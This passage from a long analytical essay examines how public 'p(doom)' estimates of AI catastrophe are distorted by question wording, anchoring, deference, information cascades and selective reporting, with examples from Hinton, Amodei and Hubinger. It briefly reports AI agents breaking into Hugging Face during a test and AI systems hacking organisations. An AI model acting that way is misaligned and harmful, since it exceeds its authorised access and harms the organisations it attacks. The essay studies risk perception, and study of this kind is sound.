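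The AI Impacts survey probably gives the best indication of how much wording affects the answers of guests with some technical knowledge. Changing the question moved the researchers' mean by a fifth and their median from 5% to 10%. That is enough to change a headline, but far smaller than the 600,000-fold drop among college graduates. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody gave the researchers the "1 in X" version.

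If these findings carry over to podcasts, spoken answers should mostly be multiples of five or ten, with finer ones near 0 and 100. The answers from Christiano, Bengio and Krakovna fit this pattern, but so does Ord's written estimate, so this is a weak test. Answers of 50 should be more common among people new to the question, and rarer if the host reads out a list of options. More guests should decline to give a number if the host starts with "Do you have a p(doom)?", since that makes "no" an acceptable reply. A question about losing control of AI should get higher answers than one about AI in general, even though it covers fewer ways for things to go wrong.

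The format of the answer should matter least to guests who already have an estimate. A host could test this by asking a guest for a percentage early on and, an hour later, asking them to complete "one chance in...". A guest who says 20% and then "five" may have a consistent idea of the size of the risk, or may just have remembered the first answer and converted it. If the second answer is "ten thousand", the guest had probably never settled on a probability.

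## Does one person's answer change the next person's?

A guest who works out a p(doom) during an interview has often heard other people's figures already. Some hosts give their own, and newspapers print those of famous researchers. If these figures affect the guest's answer, twenty published p(doom)s contain less information than twenty estimates made independently.

One person's answer could change the next person's through anchoring, deference or an information cascade. In anchoring, a person's estimate moves towards a number they have just seen, even if that number is irrelevant to the question. In deference, a person deliberately treats someone else's estimate as evidence and moves towards it. In an information cascade, people follow earlier speakers, and what they say stops reflecting their own evidence. Anchoring on an irrelevant number usually makes an estimate worse. Deference can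 improve each person's estimate while making the average of everyone's estimates worse.

### The wheel of fortune

The best-known anchoring experiment is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median of 45%. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

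The two anchors were 55 points apart and the medians 20 points apart, so the median estimate moved by about 0.36 of a point for each point of difference between the anchors. If p(doom) answers moved at the same rate, a host who asked "is it higher or lower than 50%?" would get answers about 14 or 15 points higher than one who asked about 10%.

Anchoring has held up well in later work. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues published a replication project, often called Many Labs, with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. They tested anchoring with four other questions instead of the wheel. For one, they told some people that Mount Everest was higher than 2,000 feet and others that it was lower than 45,500 feet, then asked everyone for its height. The effect was strong on all four questions.

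There is weaker evidence that numbers affect people who merely notice them. An earlier study found that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. When David Shanks and colleagues tested such incidental anchors again in 2020, they found little or no effect. A guest who has to say whether 30% is too high is therefore probably affected by the number, but one who only vaguely remembers somebody saying it may not be.

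An anchor should also matter less to someone who already has an estimate. In their question, the Bankless hosts reminded Christiano of a guest who was nearly certain of disaster, but he gave the same 10–20% he had given for a related quantity in 2021. Leike, who had no stable estimate, accepted Wiblin's entire range of 10–90%. These are only two people, and Leike may have agreed out of politeness.

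Geoffrey Hinton's remarks on the BBC programme Newsnight in September 2026 are harder to classify. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate it. Earlier that month Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If the interviewer suggested the 10% to Hinton, he was judging somebody else's number, much as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects judged the wheel's, and he might have found 5% or 20% equally reasonable.

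The wheel's number had nothing to do with Africa, so any movement towards it was anchoring. Hubinger studies the risk for a living, so Hinton could sensibly have given his estimate some weight. To separate anchoring from deference, an experimenter could show people "10%" and tell half of them it came from a wheel and the other half it came from Hubinger. Any extra movement towards 10% in the second group would be deference.

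### Hinton's two figures

Hinton has been unusually open about deferring to other people's views. In June 2024 he took part in a question session at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said that a figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew was "sort of 10 to 20%".

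Hinton's independent impression, based only on his own reasoning, is above 50%. His all-things-considered view, which also takes into account what others think, is 10–20%. Both are honest answers to "What's your p(doom)?", but the first is at least two and a half times the second.

Hinton didn't explain how he combined the opinions. Suppose he took a weighted average, used 50% for himself and 5% for other people (the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers), and ended up at 15%. If *w* is the weight on his own view, then

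50*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 15,

so *w* = 10/45, or about 0.22. In this simple model, more than three quarters of the weight behind one of the most quoted p(doom)s in the world would be on other people's judgement.

Giving that much weight to others can be reasonable. If several equally informed people disagree, each has some reason to think the mistake is their own. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post about his objections to the term, similarly calls it "kinda reasonable" for people who won't study the arguments themselves to defer to a rough consensus of people they trust. But it warns against deferring to mainstream AI experts, many of whom, it argues, have paid little attention to the arguments.

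Deferring to other people also depends on knowing what they believe. Earlier in the METR session, Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* corrects this and calls that figure "an insane degree of confidence". The mistake can hardly have mattered, because Hinton's final range was so far from Yudkowsky's view. But people who allow for others' opinions often rely on memory and hearsay, so their understanding of some of those opinions will be wrong or out of date.

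People may keep quiet about a high number because others' doubts have persuaded them or because they don't want to sound like cranks. His remark about everybody's opinions suggests persuasion, but "I don't say that" fits either motive. Listeners usually can't tell which motive applies, and most people give only one number, so listeners can't see whether they adjusted it.

Hinton gave only the lower range in some later interviews. Asked on BBC Radio 4 about the chance of an AI apocalypse, he answered "10% to 20%", according to ZME Science. TechSpot quotes him saying he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI takes over, though he called that "just a wild guess". By his own account, Hinton had reached that range by allowing for what others thought, though readers could mistake his agreement with Musk for two independent estimates.

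### Three people, one average

When some of these answers partly copy others, counting each as separate evidence is double counting. One critic of p(doom) illustrates this with a jar of beans. If many people guess the number of beans separately, some will guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels out much of the error. But suppose someone writes 1,000 on a sheet of paper and passes it to the world's most famous bean-counter. He was about to write 5,000, but he sees the 1,000, decides he is probably too high, and writes 3,000.

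His revision may well bring him closer to the truth. But the guesses on the sheet now average 2,000, whereas the two private guesses average 3,000. The first person's guess has three quarters of the weight, half from their own entry and a quarter from the expert's. By the tenth person, many guesses on the sheet could agree mainly because later people had read the earlier ones.

The same thing can happen with p(doom)s. Suppose three people have private estimates of 40%, 10% and 10%, which average 20%, and they speak in that order on a podcast. The first gives their private estimate. Each of the others gives the midpoint between their own private estimate and the average of the answers given so far.

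| Speaker | Private estimate | Average of earlier answers | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | none | 40% |
| Second | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Third | 10% | 32.5% | 21.25% |

The public answers average 28.75%, although nobody has lied or made an arithmetical mistake. The first speaker's estimate makes up all of the first answer, half of the second and three eighths of the third. Its weight in the average is therefore

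(1 + 0.5 + 0.375) / 3 = 0.625,

or 62.5%, instead of a third. The second speaker has about 21% of the weight and the third about 17%.

The order in which people answer can affect the average as much as their opinions do. If the person at 40% speaks last, the answers are 10%, 10% and 25%, and the average is 15%. If that person speaks second, the average is 16.25%. Across all possible orders, the highest average is nearly twice the lowest. Yudkowsky came early in the interviews of 2023 and was well known for it. On this model, his opinion may have had extra weight in later answers, but listeners can't tell how much without knowing what the later guests thought beforehand.

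The third speaker's 21.25% is close to the private average of 20%, which shows why deferring appeals to the speaker. But a reader would be wrong to treat the 21.25% as new evidence on top of the other two answers. A good average requires everyone's independent impression, although the all-things-considered view is better for finding out what the third person would bet on.

The critic who used the bean jar gives an extreme example. He can't describe concretely how the development of superintelligence could go well without assuming some mysterious breakthrough. In that sense his p(doom) is 100%, and he wants people to use that number if they are calculating an average. He doesn't believe that doom is certain, and his number falls a lot once he allows for his own ignorance. A commenter objected that allowing for ignorance doesn't only mean copying other people. The commenter's own estimate draws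 on comparisons such as humans meeting Neanderthals and early governments trying to train armies that wouldn't stage a coup. An all-things-considered view can therefore contain original evidence, which a reader loses by throwing the view out.

### When a choice hides the evidence

Deference can go further than it does among these three speakers, until later people's answers add no new information. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change* (1992). In their model, people make a yes-or-no choice one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

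Suppose a new restaurant is as likely to be good as bad, and each passer-by has a private tip with a 70% chance of being right. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own tip. The first two people go in, so the third can work out that both had favourable tips. Her own tip is unfavourable, but it cancels only one of theirs, so she goes in too. She would also have gone in with a favourable tip, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. Everyone after that goes in as well, even if most of their tips are unfavourable.

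The whole crowd can easily be wrong. If the restaurant is bad, the chance that the first two tips are both misleading is 0.3², or 0.09, and the chance that both are right is 0.7², or 0.49. If they differ, the next two people are in the same position as the first two. The chance that everyone ends up following a mistake is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16.

A thousand customers don't reduce that 16%, although a thousand tips put together would settle the matter almost beyond doubt.

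Stating a probability prevents this if people listen carefully. If the first two passers-by both had favourable tips, the first would say the restaurant had a 70% chance of being good, and the second would say 84%. The third would say 70% if her tip was unfavourable and 93% if it was favourable. She would go in either way, but her number shows which tip she had, so the fourth person can take that tip into account.

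Signing an open letter is a yes-or-no choice, like going into the restaurant. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* shows that the signatories included Bengio, whose p(doom) was about 20%, and Hendrycks, whose p(doom) was more than 80%. Someone who sees both names learns that each of them takes the risk seriously, but not that their estimates differ by a factor of four. A person unsure whether to sign could easily follow the famous names. If they hear 20% and 80% instead, they know that the experts disagree and have more reason to think for themselves.

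For the same reason, p(doom)s should be less prone to cascades than signatures are. A listener who knew the three podcast speakers' averaging rule could work out their private estimates. The second speaker's is 2 × 25 − 40 = 10%, and the third's is 2 × 21.25 − 32.5 = 10%.

Real listeners don't know the rule, because guests seldom explain whose estimates they have heard or how far they moved towards them. Rounding also makes the calculation less reliable. If the second speaker rounds 25% up to 30%, the listener will work out a private estimate of 20% instead of 10%. Listeners can still learn more from the numbers than they would from signatures, but much less than they could in the model.

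### Seeing other people's guesses

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders in a year. The students answered each question five times and were paid for accuracy. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw no one else's answers, the average of their group of twelve, or all twelve estimates.

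When the students saw other answers, the spread of their estimates shrank, but the group's average didn't get significantly more accurate. Sometimes the estimates converged away from the truth, leaving the right answer at the edge of the group's range or outside it. The students still became more confident. Someone who saw only the last round might have trusted the estimates more because they agreed closely, though the students knew little more about Switzerland than at the start.

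Simon Farrell replied the same year that the students had benefited as individuals. Someone with a wild guess usually improves it by moving towards the group, even if the group's average doesn't change. His point is compatible with Lorenz and colleagues' result, since the bean-counter may improve his own guess while making the sheet less useful.

Seeing other people's answers can improve a group's average. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola placed people in online networks and let them revise their estimates. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate, because people with better first guesses tended to revise them less. When everyone could see one central person's estimate, the group moved towards it, which helped only if that person happened to be right.

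Discussion of AI risk looks more like the network with a central person. Many people hear Hinton's or Yudkowsky's figure, but few of them ever tell either man their own. Unlike a question about Switzerland, p(doom) has no answer that someone can look up, so nobody can check whether the famous people are the accurate ones, or whether those who refuse to change their minds know something others don't.

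### Alexander's eight figures

In March 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ended a list of other people's estimates with his own, which was around 33%. The eight entries before it were 2%, 3%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 30%, 35%, 50% and more than 90%.

Alexander's number falls between the 30% he gave for the average person working on alignment and the 35% of Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster. It is also close to the average of the eight figures on the list, which is about 29% using the midpoint of each range and 90% for Yudkowsky. This is what one would expect if Alexander had looked at what informed people thought and settled somewhere in the middle.

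We would expect the same pattern if the other figures hadn't influenced him. He had been writing about AI risk for years and could have had about a third in mind long before he made the list. His "if you force me" and his admitted wavering suggest that the number wasn't firm, but they don't show that the other figures changed it. The order on the page doesn't show this either, because he could have chosen his own number before listing the others. With eight figures spread between 2% and 90%, most answers he could have given would have been near one of them.

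An estimate that Alexander wrote down before compiling the list would help show whether the list influenced his answer. If he had written 60% in 2022, deference or anchoring would be a good explanation for the 33%, although a change in the evidence could also explain it. If he had already written 33%, the list would have had little effect on his answer. The post is better evidence of what its readers saw. Anyone who formed an opinion after reading it had nine figures to start from, and later lists offered dozens.

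### Have the answers converged?

The published extremes haven't moved closer together since 2023, as they should have if people were mostly copying one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reprints eleven well-known estimates, from less than 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Even in the same policy debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball less than 0.1%.

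The range is a poor test, though, because it depends only on the two most extreme answers and can never shrink as interviewers question more people. Everyone between 5% and 50% could move to 15% without changing it. Lorenz and colleagues measured the spread of the whole group's answers and followed the same people from round to round. Nobody seems to have done that for p(doom).

People may also have reasons to resist being influenced by other people's numbers. Yudkowsky complains that the number works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* adds that people with a low p(doom) often recommend ignoring anyone whose number is too high, and vice versa. If people ignore numbers far from their own and are influenced by those close to it, answers could cluster into separate camps without the overall range narrowing. The average answer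 would then fall between the camps, where few people's estimates are.

The X-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a stronger test because it followed the same people through four months of argument. Participants made their first forecasts alone and later saw other people's numbers and reasons. Both the AI specialists and the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts. At the end, the specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

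The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Weeks of reading and discussion again did little to change their estimates. According to the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group finished with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group with 0.12%.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that everyone simply adopts other people's numbers. But they apply best to people who already had an estimate. Participants had written down their estimates before they met the other side. A person who has defended 3% for a month may not want to give it up, while someone hearing the question for the first time has no earlier answer to defend. The tournament also took place before p(doom) became famous, when there were fewer public estimates to copy.

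### The survey of December 2024

The largest recent set of answers comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 1,489 people answered one of three versions of the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Of these, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The political writer Richard Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, which are consistent with Portfolio's figures and mean that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less.

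These researchers' answers hadn't converged. The middle half ranged from 1% to 25%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything and asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers.

The median answer to the most general version of the question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio. A year of interviews and headlines about p(doom) might have raised researchers' estimates, but AI also improved over that year, and the two surveys had different respondents. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change.

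Researchers could also have been copying an earlier survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its first survey, from 2016, was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so many respondents had probably seen results from the series before they took part. But if the published median of 5% had strongly anchored their answers, the new median should have stayed near it, and it doubled. This is only weak evidence against anchoring, because other influences could have raised the median at the same time.

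### Why so many people say 10%

In September 2026, several people gave figures around 10% within a few weeks. After Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Hinton's remark on Newsnight, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda had earlier declined to give a p(doom) in an interview, saying that asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

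Nanda may not have picked up the number from Hubinger, because his interview was one of a series of recordings and he may have made it before Hubinger's post. The matching figures also don't show that their estimates are close. "At least 10%" is a minimum, so Hubinger could privately believe 15% and Nanda 40%, and both could still choose 10% as a level that is plainly too high for comfort.

Answers can also cluster when nobody copies anyone. People round, so beliefs of 8%, 11% and 13% may all be reported as "10%". Researchers also read the same papers and saw the same news in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. People who reason separately from the same facts should often reach similar numbers. Their agreement is still weaker support for a number than agreement based on different evidence, because a misleading fact would skew all their estimates.

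The way interviewers choose their guests could also produce a cluster. Nanda's interview was part of a series by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former employees of the large AI laboratories. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, Palisade found them through its own contacts, mostly people with something to say agreed to take part, and safety teams were over-represented. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. Anyone who thought the risk was one in a million had less reason to take part. Even so, the interviewees didn't all say 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

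Comparing the public figures with the survey shows a clear selection effect. Only LeCun's estimate is below 10% among the eleven in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, while 49% of researchers in the December 2024 survey answered below 10%. The questions weren't identical, and eleven is a small number, but if half of the people who could have been listed were below 10%, a random eleven would include at most one of them only about 0.6% of the time. People who answer low are evidently much less likely to appear on such a list. The self-selected audience at the Harvard event was even further from the researchers, with a mean of 50.5% before the talk, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

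The surveys also have selection problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Others who disliked the questions may have done the same. In 2024, about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, Portfolio reports, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal where AI Impacts found its names. The survey may therefore miss some of the least worried people and some of the best informed.

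To measure copying, a podcast could ask guests to write down a sealed estimate before the recording. The host would then mention a figure of 5% to a random half of the guests and 50% to the rest before asking for their p(doom). If the spoken answers moved from the sealed estimates towards the host's figure, the figure must have influenced them. To separate anchoring on a number from deference to an expert, the host could tell some guests that the figure came from a random draw and others that it came from a respected researcher.

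The sealed estimates would be useful even without the experiment. If they already clustered at 10%, the host couldn't have caused the clustering, though the guests might have copied other people earlier. Asking each guest for several other probabilities would show how coarsely they round. Asking a random sample of researchers the same question would show how unusual the guests' answers are.

Shared evidence is the hardest to separate from copying, because people usually see news about AI and other people's reactions to it together. A researcher would need to ask the same people repeatedly and record which public estimates they had seen. After an event like the Hugging Face attack, the researcher could compare people who had only read about it with people who had also seen someone's new p(doom). If both groups' answers moved by the same amount, the event would explain the change. If only the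 answers of those who had seen the new figures moved towards them, several headlines reporting 10% might be based largely on one person's estimate.

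## What happened to the answers after the interviews?

After an interview, reporters choose which words to quote and add their own explanations. People who compile lists reduce the answer to a figure, and later writers may copy that figure without checking the interview. All of this has happened to Dario Amodei's p(doom) since 2023, and enough of his own wording survives to show what changed.

### Amodei's 25%

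In July 2023 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked Amodei, on stage at a conference in Utah, whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei guessed that things would go "really well" but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Oreskovic reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023). He gave the percentage without being asked for one. Earlier in the session he sorted the dangers into three groups, from bias and misinformation in the short term to AI that people can't stop or control in the long term. He didn't specify which of these he meant by going wrong.

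Amodei gave a wider range on 6 October, in a podcast interview with the software investor Logan Bartlett. He put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, according to NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023). His answer indicates the scale of the disaster, but a disaster that large could leave most people alive. The episode's title, *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, includes a year, but the answer as quoted has no deadline.

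Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, repeated Amodei's phrase and the full range that month. IBTimes UK reported that the chance of AI "destroying the world" could be as high as 25%, and gave his phrase about civilisation in the next sentence. NewsBusters, a conservative American site that criticises the media, used the headline "AI Has One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans", although its article quoted the full range.

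That headline made the answer more frightening by dropping the lower end of the range and by replacing a civilisation-scale disaster with the end of humanity. If Amodei thought that half of such disasters would kill everyone, his estimate of the chance of extinction would be 5–12.5%, and the headline's 25% would be two to five times too high.

Amodei answered again in September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington. "I really hate that term," he began, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling future, so he was probably contrasting two outcomes rather than covering every possibility.

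Coverage of this one answer described three different outcomes. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". In its post on X, Axios used the phrase "ends in disaster". TechRadar reprinted the post in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* but took Amodei to mean a range of problems, including serious misuse of AI and threats to "societal systems".

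Axios also reported that Amodei had given 25% before, but that was the top of his earlier range, 10% to 25%, so his answer may have gone up. The new figure is more than 40% higher than the middle of that range, 17.5%. Someone who remembered the range could have asked him whether he had become more worried.

A year later, Axios cited the 25% again in an article about public alarm over extinction. This time the reporter quoted Amodei's words, "really, really badly", but used them as evidence that other leading figures had long shared a colleague's fear of human extinction. The same week, another Axios reporter gave Amodei's estimate as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which is closer to what he said in 2023. Neither article mentioned that he hated the term "p(doom)".

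The online list of public figures' p(doom)s that gives Altman's as ">0%" gives Amodei's as 10–25%, dated 17 September 2025. The range comes from the October 2023 podcast, but the date is that of the Axios conference. The article linked beside the entry gives 25% and no lower figure.

### Shear and Khan

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, is on the same list at 5–50%, with no date. In an interview in June 2023, he gave no specific figure but said the probability could be as high as 50%, according to Manifold's *P(Doom) - Emmett Shear*, a page where people bet on what his next answer will be.

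Five months after that interview, OpenAI's board made Shear interim chief executive for a few days. The list now describes him as the company's former interim chief, so his range reads like the judgement of someone who had already run a leading AI laboratory, though he gave it before he worked there.

The betting page's rules exclude any range wider than 15 percentage points, so Shear's 5–50% would not qualify. Any other range counts as its midpoint. In the rules' example, 10–25% becomes 17.5%. Amodei gave that range in 2023, but he never gave the midpoint as his answer. At one point the bets, mostly made with play money, implied that Shear's next answer would be about 37%.

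Lina Khan's entry, "c. 15%", comes with even less information, with no date, event or conditions. She gave the figure while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition. The list correctly calls her a former chair, but in May 2026 PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* still listed her as "head of FTC", more than a year after she had left. A reader could easily mistake an old answer for the current view of a serving regulator, or even for an official assessment.

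### Three people at 5–50%

By November 2026 the list of public figures' p(doom)s had 39 names, nine of them without a date. Each person had one row, whether they had spent decades on the subject or, like the live streamer Destiny, answered on a podcast. A few rows had footnotes. Because the figures were all in one column, they were easy to read as measurements of the same thing.

Three people in that column are listed at 5–50%, and no two of them are known to have meant the same event. Shear's entry doesn't specify an event. Shane Legg's is his 2011 answer to Kruel, without the "I don't know" or the one-year limit. The list also dates that answer to 23 May 2025, apparently the day somebody looked up the interview, so it appears fourteen years newer than it is.

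The third is Scott Aaronson, whose figure, according to his footnote, depends on the definition of doom and covers "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" with AI as one of the causes. A nuclear war that AI helped to start would presumably count. His figure in the Astral Codex Ten list of March 2023 was 2%. A broader definition could explain much of the increase, though he may also have become far more pessimistic.

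Geoffrey Irving's 50% also comes with a note that it assumes people create superintelligence, so his unconditional figure could be much lower.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, warns in the introduction to its list of estimates that people define doom differently and that missing time limits make comparison "a bit difficult". Its notes on individual entries also help. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the group, gives an estimate of 40% and adds that the remaining 60% is largely "we can pause". His 40% therefore already allows for the chance that his own campaign succeeds.

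Notes like these can disappear. In a 2024 copy, PauseAI specified that Vitalik Buterin's figure "means AI takeover", but the May 2026 copy has no such note. Buterin had given a new answer on a podcast in between, so somebody may have removed the note along with the old number. A reader of the later copy can't tell whether his figure still refers to AI takeover.

The same list mixes experts with other ways to die, including a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and a shark attack. Ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder each time, kill the player with probability

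1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84,

and the entry comes just above Dan Hendrycks, whose p(doom) is over 80%. Amodei is just above a single pull, which is 1 in 6 or about 16.7%. His place fits the midpoint of his range, 17.5%, since a ranked list needs a single position for every entry. The comparisons make the numbers vivid, but they also make personal judgements look like known odds.

A list can avoid most of these problems by describing the event beside each estimate. A table on the AI Impacts wiki includes two estimates from Toby Ord, 0.1 for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 and 0.2 for humanity losing control of its future if something more intelligent appears this century. It also includes Nate Soares's estimate of 0.77 for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that can plan and act strategically. A table like this is slower to read, but it makes clear that Ord's two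 estimates are for different events and don't reflect a change of mind.

Other people have nevertheless used the simpler lists as sources. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a page about possible futures of AI, refers readers to PauseAI's list for compiled estimates. *Stop trusting the extinction math*, published by the data journalist Amanda Shendruk in September 2026, includes a table of five p(doom)s, all of which match the list of public figures closely enough to suggest that she copied them. The article defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, so Amodei's 10–25% again becomes a chance of everyone dying. The table, which appears under the heading "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)", also includes Altman, although he never gave a number.

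### "I personally think it is >10%"

The most widely heard p(doom) so far came from a resignation post rather than an interview. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". X had shown the post more than 70 million times by the next evening and more than 110 million times later that week. Those are displays rather than readers, but no earlier p(doom) story is known to have had nearly as many.

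The passage that made news contained no percentage, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one when he publicly backed Coxon that night. He wrote that he and others really did believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Axios, he also acknowledged that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

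Hubinger gave his estimate without being asked. His short post specified both the event, the death of all humans, and the period, ten years. In 2023, Christiano had specified both only in his written breakdown, which the headlines ignored. By writing "personally", Hubinger made clear that he was not speaking for the company, and he attached no condition such as the arrival of superintelligence. He left open only how far above 10% his estimate was.

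A deadline makes a figure easier to use. Globaia converts some estimates of extinction risk into yearly ones, but explains that it can't do this for the 10% from the latest survey of AI researchers, because the question set no date. Hubinger's minimum can be converted. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a yearly risk *r* such that

(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9,

which makes *r* about 1%. He probably doesn't think the risk is spread evenly, since AI is changing so quickly, but at least the calculation is possible.

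The time limit also makes Hubinger's answer more alarming than it looks beside older ones. Axios listed it with Hinton's 10–20% and Elon Musk's 20%, which the article gave without a time limit. Hubinger's figure without a time limit would have to be at least as high as his figure for the decade, and could be much higher.

### How the sentence changed in a week

Several outlets repeated Hubinger's estimate accurately at first and then changed it. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a seven-minute television interview on 9 September, includes both versions. The Los Angeles Times worded the estimate one way in its article and another way in the summary above it, and Shendruk quoted the post before restating it. L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, was still explaining the episode at the start of December.

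| Version | Whose estimate | Figure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | His own | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| PBS News Hour, presenter's question | Coxon's | Roughly 10% | None |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | Researchers at Anthropic | More than 10% | This decade |
| Shendruk, restatement | Hubinger's | More than 10% | By 2030 |
| L'Express | Coxon's | 10% | Within ten years |

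The shorter deadline matters most. "Within the next decade" runs to September 2036, while "this decade" ends in 2030. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, so the two rewritten versions more than double the risk for those years. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", and the most likely explanation is that someone combined his deadline with Hubinger's number.

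Crediting Hubinger's number to Coxon also changed who was vouching for it. Coxon had just resigned in protest, while Hubinger still ran the relevant team, so they had different reasons to speak, and some viewers would trust one more than the other. Even the first, mostly accurate version on PBS News Hour changed Hubinger's "I personally" to "we think".

Still, every version said that the number was about the end of humanity, whereas many of those who reported Amodei's and Christiano's answers had to guess what the speaker meant by doom. A few outlets are a small sample, but it seems reasonable that a detail will survive better if it is in the sentence people quote. The deadline was in the same sentence but survived less well, perhaps because Coxon's post gave a very similar deadline.

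### Why people took this one as an alarm

Axios described the panic as beginning when millions of people discovered that AI researchers discuss p(doom) estimates at all. The size of the number can't explain the reaction, since Amodei had given 25% on a public stage a year earlier and many people in the field had published higher figures.

Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, who had interviewed Coxon, offered other reasons on PBS News Hour. Coxon was leaving the industry, so he seemed to have less to gain from talking up its products. AI systems had recently hacked several organisations. And Coxon's colleagues backed him rather than distancing themselves. Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and are more afraid in private. If he is right, published p(doom)s from the laboratories may be lower than what people there believe. But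 this is one former employee's account, and the fears he heard privately may have come from an unrepresentative group of friends.

According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post either as a publicity blunder or as deliberate scaremongering by Anthropic, which was weeks from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. People who trust the speaker tend to hear a percentage as a confession, while those who don't hear an advertisement for powerful technology.

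The alarm's effect on politics is unclear. According to the Los Angeles Times, Senator Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing on the dangers of AI the following week, but he had already written to the companies in August to urge a pause and then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The governor of California signed two AI laws in the same week as the posts, but state legislators must have passed them earlier, so neither can have been a response to Hubinger's 10%.

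### Explaining p(doom) to new readers

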